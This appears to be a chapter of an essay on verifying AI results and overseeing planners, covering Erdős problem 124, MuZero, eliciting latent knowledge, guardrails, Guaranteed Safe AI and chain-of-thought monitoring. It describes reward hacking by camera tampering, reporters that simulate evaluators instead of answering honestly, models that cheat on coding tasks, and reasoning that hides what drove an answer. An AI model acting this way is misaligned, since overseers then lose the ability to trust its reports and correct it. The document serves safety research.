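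Running the check can also take a lot of computing power and memory. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check it. He could check it only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The printed proof can also differ from the Lean one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the printed argument. The Lean theorem still holds. Its statement came from an existing public collection, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), so OpenAI's system did not choose what it had to prove. But readers cannot rely on the Lean proof to verify the steps in the printed version.

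### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 124. In a discussion opened by Nguyễn (2025), *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Buzzard asked someone to confirm the statement before people got excited. Bloom replied that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had posed two versions of the problem and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The harder version, from a 1996 paper, apparently remained open.

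The problem concerns sums of powers of several bases, using each power of each base at most once. The bases must be at least 3 and satisfy

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once. In the easier version, each base also supplies its zeroth power, which is 1, so the available numbers are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. Each is at most one more than the total of all the numbers before it, so by a known result, Brown's criterion, they can be added to make every whole number.

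The same argument works for any permitted bases. If x is the next number on the list, the powers of each base d that come before it add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these totals for all the bases gives at least x − 1, as the criterion requires.

The harder version leaves out the 1s and requires that the bases have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7, the list now begins with 3, and the criterion fails immediately. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Nobody had noticed that this made the problem easy until Aristotle solved it within hours. Bloom speculated that Erdős had written the problem down wrongly in 1997.

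The Lean statement initially contained another mistake, an unintended assumption, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not need it. Lean could not have detected either problem. Recognizing that the proof answered a different question required someone who knew the earlier paper.

### Why searches tend to solve misstated problems

*OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures about number sequences, points out that misstated conjectures are probably easier to settle than correctly stated ones. A search that tries many conjectures will therefore tend to return misstated ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conjectures are misstated, and a system settles half of those but only 1% of the rest. It will settle 25 misstated conjectures and about 10 correctly stated ones, so more than 70% of its successes will be answers to the wrong question.

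In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI agent on 700 Erdős problems. An AI verifier narrowed the responses to 212, and mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of them. Of these, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had intended. The other 50 proofs were in ordinary language, but formal versions could have passed the proof checker Lean too, because the errors were in how the problems were written or interpreted. The mathematicians spent the most effort checking whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem.

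Selecting and reviewing problems carefully can help. According to *OEIS Open*, people reviewed all 44 conjectures that an earlier system had resolved and found no misstatements. The maintainers of the Formal Conjectures collection also look for errors by regularly running AI systems that try to prove or disprove its statements. A person inspects any result for an open problem. These inspections mostly uncover misstatements, and contributors have fixed 291 so far. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources, although only three of those weakened the claim.

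Finding such errors takes less effort before the search begins. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize the theory of machine learning in Lean, had three false target statements that survived several rounds of AI review. The AI agent kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The project recommends that people review every statement before proof attempts begin.

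### Is checking easier than producing?

A common argument for the safety of search is that people can check an answer more easily than they can find one. This is true of the circle problem. AlphaEvolve took many generations of programs to find the arrangement, but checking it requires only comparing 325 pairs of circles and confirming that each circle lies inside the square.

Epoch AI, which builds tests for AI systems, warns that even with results like this, programs that check mathematical objects can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. It therefore requires formal proofs in one of its tests.

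The argument is weaker for a 1,000-line program. People can run it on test cases in seconds, but to know how it behaves on other inputs they have to understand it or prove something about it. That may take longer than writing a simpler program themselves.

It is weaker still for a policy, which responds to whatever it encounters. A box-clearing controller that fails in 1% of rooms has a 5% chance of passing 300 trials in a row, so if a search tests 1,000 such controllers, about 49 will pass. The owner should therefore test the chosen controller again in new rooms. If it passes 300 new trials, the owner can be 95% confident that it fails in no more than about 1% of rooms like those. The trials give no such assurance about rooms that differ from the tested ones, such as a room with a mirror or a child in it.

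Checking also takes human attention, which does not grow with the number of results. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts for this reason. They argue that a theorem becomes shared knowledge only after people have read, criticized and generalized it, and that unread proofs make the valuable ones harder to find. Their argument is stronger for understanding than for correctness. A Lean proof of a carefully checked statement gives good reason to believe a theorem that nobody understands, but it does not explain why the theorem is true.

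### Search and design

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a related difficulty in his essay "Inaccessible Information". In his example, people who have machine learning but don't know the law of gravity train a model that accurately predicts the planets' positions. The model has presumably learned something equivalent to the law, but they cannot read it from the model's millions of numbers. They could also train the model to explain itself, but because they don't know the right explanation, they can reward explanations only for sounding plausible, and the model may learn to produce plausible but false ones.

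One reply concluded that the problem is relying on search. Engineers design aeroplanes and microwave ovens from principles they understand, perhaps using search for some of the parts, rather than producing random versions and keeping those that score well. A design comes with reasons to expect it to work, which people can examine before they build anything, whereas a search shows only that a candidate passed its test.

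Christiano answered that search was performing far better than design in AI and that nobody had a record of competitive designs to build on. Another commenter described the history of AI as a long attempt to engineer sophisticated systems without search, which went poorly until researchers began using search on a very large scale. The mathematical results of 2026 strengthen this answer, since they came from models that people trained rather than designed by hand. But the answer concerns performance and does not address the argument about understanding.

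In practice, many systems combine design and search. Engineers designed AlphaZero's tree search and trained the network that guides it. AlphaEvolve searches for programs, which people can read, and its users sometimes let a run continue, hoping to find a simpler solution that they could understand and learn from. Design also has limits. One commenter pointed out that even if people understood every part of an AI system when they switched it on, the system would change as it learned, and after it had read a book, part of its knowledge would again come from a search.

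## Overseeing planning systems

The owner of the box-clearing search finds out what a controller does by running it. The owner of a planner has more ways to oversee it. A planner chooses a plan before the robot moves, so the owner can read the plan and block it. It also predicts what will happen, so the owner can compare its predictions with what actually happens. In many designs the objective is a separate part, which the owner can replace without retraining the rest of the system.

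How much these advantages help depends mainly on the world model. Pandya's block-pushing planner needs an extra component to turn its 128 numbers into positions that a person can understand. Some planners have no such component, and their predictions may not describe the world at all.

### MuZero and value equivalence

DeepMind's MuZero uses much the same tree search as AlphaZero, but without being given the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three connected networks. The first turns the current position into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates from each hidden state which moves are promising and how much reward will follow.

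Training runs the model through five recorded moves and adjusts its parameters θ to reduce

Σ [ ℓ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖².

Each ℓ measures the gap between a target and the model's prediction of it. The targets are the reward received (u), the later result (z) and the moves the tree search favoured (π), and the corresponding predictions are r, v and p. No term compares the hidden state with the board or the screen, so the hidden state can take any form that helps to predict the three targets.

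The aim is value equivalence, which means that a sequence of moves starting from the same real situation earns the same total reward in the model as in reality. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) generalized this idea so that a model has to be right only for a chosen set of policies and value functions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), fewer models qualify as the set grows, until only the true one is left. With a small set, a model that predicts value correctly can still be wrong about what anyone would observe.

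A box-clearing planner of this kind can save computation by ignoring details that don't affect its score, such as the colour of the walls. But a clear floor and a blocked camera both earn ten points, so if the run ends there, the model doesn't need to distinguish them either. The hidden state might not record the difference, in which case the owner could not recover it from there. If the hidden boxes affected later scores, tracking them would help the model predict those scores.

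### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero's hidden states have some meaning in practice. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) mapped them for simple control tasks and found that situations with similar values lay close together. The model had also captured essential parts of how the tasks worked, although its only training signal was the reward.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder together with MuZero on five games to turn its hidden states back into pictures, then compared these with the real ones. They also tested how well MuZero played when it searched more positions per move.

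| Game | Decoded picture | Effect of searching thousands of positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Go (9 × 9 board) | Stones accurate | Better play |
| Gomoku (five in a row) | Some blurry, misplaced stones | Better play |
| Pong | Ball blurry | No change |
| Breakout | Ball missing | Worse play |
| Ms. Pacman | Moving objects unclear | Worse play |

The decoded pictures got worse as the model predicted further ahead and when positions were unfamiliar. Adding the decoder had little overall effect on playing strength, so making a model more readable need not make it weaker. However, training the decoder also shaped the hidden states, so a MuZero trained without a decoder may be harder to read. In Breakout, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong unless training weighted them heavily.

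Guei and colleagues also examined a search tree for Gomoku. Some branches placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won. These branches would make no sense to a person reading them, yet the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. In Go, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out when the search averaged them. A planner can therefore choose a good move based partly on impossible events, which makes its search tree a poor explanation of the move.

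*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions of 80 agents trained on three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and playing Breakout. The learned models predicted the rewards of each agent's usual behaviour almost perfectly over short periods, but their errors grew with the number of steps and were larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

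The researchers then removed the learned preferences that normally guide the search, so that it could explore any action. This "free search" worked to some degree on the pole task but failed completely on the other two. It did much better with a perfect model. From this, He and colleagues conclude that the usual preferences keep the planner in situations where its model is accurate.

This limits what an overseer can learn by comparing predictions with what happens. A long record of accurate predictions covers the agent's usual behaviour, but the next plan may be unusual. The comparison also would not expose the camera trick, since the planner predicts ten points and receives ten.

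### The vault problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) showed why it may not be enough for a model to predict pictures that people can examine before approving a plan. Its example is an AI that protects a diamond in a vault by operating many machines. The AI considers many sequences of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each one. People judge some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

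Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The camera's video would look the same in both cases, so people would approve both sequences.

To predict the second video correctly, the model must have used information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for information that a model uses but that does not appear in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means training the model to report this information. People could then ask whether the diamond is still there and reject the plan if the answer is no, without understanding how the tampering works.

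An obvious method is to add a part that answers questions, which they call the reporter, and train it on situations that people understand. The difficulty is that two very different reporters could give the same answers in training. A "direct translator" converts the model's own information into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. For the box-clearing robot, the question might be whether any boxes are left on the floor:

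| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view of an empty floor | No | No |
| Clear view of six boxes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten boxes, with the arm obviously over the lens | Yes | Yes |
| Ten boxes, with a photograph of an empty floor over the lens | Yes | No |

If people can label only the first three situations, both reporters get perfect scores. If the owner mislabels a situation like the fourth, training will favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistake.

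More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues recommend using several independent sensors. But they consider it unstable to keep adding sensors to catch a system that searches for plans that look good on all of them.

### Where work on ELK stands

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or would at least understand why it was so difficult. Their organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then held a contest for proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a strategy of rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, but the videos are identical, a human simulator gives the same answer in both. Different answers would be a hopeful sign, but they could also come from a reporter that responds to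 an irrelevant detail.

The Alignment Research Center's next idea was to look at why the model makes a prediction. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases where the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there from cases where it predicts the same picture because somebody will tamper with the camera. If the calculation behind a prediction differed from the usual one, people could treat the plan as suspicious without asking the model anything.

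*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a recent account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this approach as "mostly on the back burner". The researcher could not explain how it would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either. ARC now tries to estimate how a network will behave from its internal structure, without assuming that unseen behaviour resembles what people have already seen. For simple networks with random parameters, it can estimate the average output more efficiently than by running the network on sample inputs. ARC does not yet have a comparable method for the structure that training adds, which is what matters for a trained planner.

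Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that every network's behaviour has an explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding one is practical.

Meanwhile, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have proved part of the original worry. They define an answer as honest if it is the one that the system itself considers most probable. Their two main results concern an evaluator, human or automatic, that rewards the answers it believes to be true:

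- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that earns the best possible reward in all situations simulates the evaluator instead of answering honestly.
- Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, training may still produce a simulator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other situation. This holds for any training method that does not favour one fully capable system over another.

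The second result shows that correct feedback on behaviour cannot rule out a simulator, not that training will produce one. The theorem does not cover methods that favour some internal workings over others, and Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on tools that examine a network's insides. They also assume that people and the AI divide the world into the same variables. Without that assumption, it is harder even to say what an honest answer would be.

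*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes another approach to the problem. It trains a language model under several levels of oversight and includes the level in the input. After training, users ask for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator, one that never took part in the training. The method relies on evidence that models often contain relevant information they do not reliably express. Friedl and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether a model extends the pattern towards the truth or towards what a more careful person would believe.

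### LeCun's guardrails and Byrnes's reply

Other proposals focus on the objective. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, outlined an AI that plans by minimizing a cost. A world model predicts the results of possible actions, and a cost module scores those results. One part of the cost, the intrinsic cost, is fixed by design, and a trainable part learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun has since argued that engineers can make such systems safe by adding guardrails, which are extra objectives that every plan must satisfy before the system acts.

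For the box-clearing robot, a guardrail could forbid any plan in which the arm passes in front of the camera. The planner would check the arm's predicted position and reject the camera trick, regardless of its predicted score. The owner could add this rule in an afternoon, without retraining the world model. A search system can also have such a rule, but it normally has to run a controller to check whether the controller breaks it.

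Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He accepts that the design could lead to controllable and even kind AI, but only if somebody solves a hard technical problem centred on the intrinsic cost. Nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would reliably make an AI kind. Byrnes compares this cost to people's innate drives, such as the drive to avoid pain.

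The camera rule is easy because it concerns the position of an arm. A rule against misleading the owner is much harder, since engineers would have to find the part of the world model that represents the owner's beliefs. LeCun's preferred world models also predict abstract representations instead of complete pictures, so engineers would first have to work out what those representations mean.

A guardrail also needs a safe action to fall back on when no plan passes its check. Younger's planners had a safety check, but they carried out plans that failed it when they found nothing safer. A box-clearing robot could stop, but stopping is not always safe for a car on a motorway.

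*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's design in response to Byrnes, and argues that looking for flaws in the design would be good practice even if nobody builds it. As of 2026, what to write in the objective is still an open problem. The ARC researcher notes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and calls this the most neglected part of ARC's own plan. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that develops world models, so better world models may arrive before anyone knows how to write the guardrails.

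### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, describes an approach that requires a world model, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the world model. When certainty is impossible, the verifier can instead prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

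Such a proof covers every plan that the specification applies to, including ones that nobody has thought of. But it applies to the real world only as far as the model does. Suppose the proof limits the chance of harm in the model to p over n steps, and the model's probability for any event at each step is wrong by at most δ. The real chance of harm is then at most

p + nδ.

If p and δ are both one in 10,000, the guaranteed limit on the risk of a 1,000-step plan is about 10%, a thousand times the limit proved in the model. Like the safe horizon, this is a worst case, and the real risk could be far lower. The calculation also requires knowing δ.

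Andrew Dickson similarly argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols and that nobody has a precise enough model of most physical situations that matter. Since then, AI has written Lean proofs as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, so producing proofs is less of an obstacle than it was.

Models and specifications have not become easier to check as quickly as proofs have. Lean can check a proof that a robot's controller never moves an arm above a certain height in a given model, but it cannot confirm that the model's motors behave like the real ones or that height is the right thing to limit. The approach is therefore most promising for closed systems with a few well-understood parts, and no such guarantee covers a general-purpose AI system working in the open world.

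### Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use the theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to develop the idea.

A Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for a planner. Before the box-clearing robot moved, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the robot's plan would cause harm. If the estimate exceeded a limit such as 1%, the robot would not carry out the plan. The owner would no longer have to write a rule for each trick. The Scientist AI has no goals, so it would gain no reward from a bad plan.

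But a predictor without goals can still give dishonest answers. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems such as Scientist AI. A predictor that learned about hidden facts from people's labels could predict what people would say about a plan instead of what would happen. Scientist AI, Bengio's design, is meant to avoid this by explaining observations rather than imitating or pleasing people. The theorem does not rule out that this would work, but it means that correct answers in training would not be enough to show that it had.

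The predictor also faces selection pressure from the planner. Suppose the planner compares a million plans, 10,000 of them are harmful, and the predictor misses one harmful plan in 10,000. On average, one harmful plan gets through. If that plan scores highest, the planner will choose it, even though neither system was trying to deceive the other.

### Retargeting the search

Training can also produce an inner planner that nobody wrote, as the Sokoban network suggests. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed that researchers "retarget the search" in such a network. If the network contains a general method for reaching goals, they could find the part that represents its current goal and replace that goal with one they choose. Training would then no longer need to produce the right goal.

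Wentworth expects planners to have a search method that accepts different goals, because a planner often breaks a problem into smaller ones and applies the same search to each. People are similarly flexible, as when an office manager finds housing for visitors one week and settles a neighbour's complaint the next. Researchers would replace only the outermost goal and leave the planner free to set the smaller ones.

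A critic replied that search takes a lot of computation, so a network could consider only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, perhaps ten or a million. Most of the work would then be choosing which plans to consider. If training had shaped that choice for the old goal, changing how the network compares the plans at the end might achieve little. Suppose the box-clearing robot's generator has learned to propose 20 fast, careless plans. Given a new objective that rewards gentle handling, the robot would pick the gentlest of the 20, which could still break the boxes.

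Wentworth answered that some rules of thumb for planning work for many goals. In a maze, for example, a planner can ignore the walls and estimate the distance to a destination as a straight line. This rule can be used for any destination because it relies on the maze being a flat space.

Experiments with MuZero by He and colleagues support the critic, at least for that kind of planner. The learned preferences steer the search towards old behaviour, and without them the search enters situations where the model is unreliable. A value-equivalent model is also hard to retarget because it predicts the old reward directly, and a new reward may depend on details that the model never learned. Pandya's planner would be easier to retarget, since its model predicts positions and a separate formula scores them.

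Researchers have made the Sokoban network take a longer route by changing its internal activity, but the puzzle and its goal stayed the same. In the most capable models, nobody knows where a goal would be, or whether there is a single goal to replace. Christiano describes GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, as "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". Even if researchers found where to insert a new goal, they would still have to decide what it should be, and Wentworth agrees that this decision remains hard.

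### Written reasoning as a partly readable plan

Reasoning models' plans are easier to read than MuZero's because these models often write them out in ordinary words before acting. An overseer can read this text, or have another model read it, and stop the action.

In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to monitor one that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it read the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The cheating model sometimes wrote its plan to cheat explicitly in its reasoning, while the resulting code could look ordinary.

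Overseers have reason to expect useful written reasoning, usually called "chain of thought", when a language model works on a difficult task. The model can do only a limited amount of calculation for each token, and writing down intermediate results lets it use them later. A complicated plan is therefore more likely to leave a trace in the text than a simple one. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a Google DeepMind paper by Scott Emmons and colleagues whose title states the main finding: *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

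However, the text may be incomplete. In another 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint could still look like a full explanation.

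Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In experiments by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, two Claude models gamed their tasks even without written reasoning, so those exploits did not depend on steps that an overseer could read. Liu and colleagues' model wrote out its strategies for exploiting regulations, but the text does not necessarily explain why training had favoured them. Monitoring written reasoning is also becoming harder as models advance.

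An overseer should therefore give much more weight to a stated plan to cheat than to the absence of one. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks, states its plan to cheat in a quarter of those cases, and never states such a plan when it is honest. A stated plan then proves that the model cheated. But if the model states no such plan, the chance that it cheated falls only from 10% to 7.7%, so the overseer still has to check the work.
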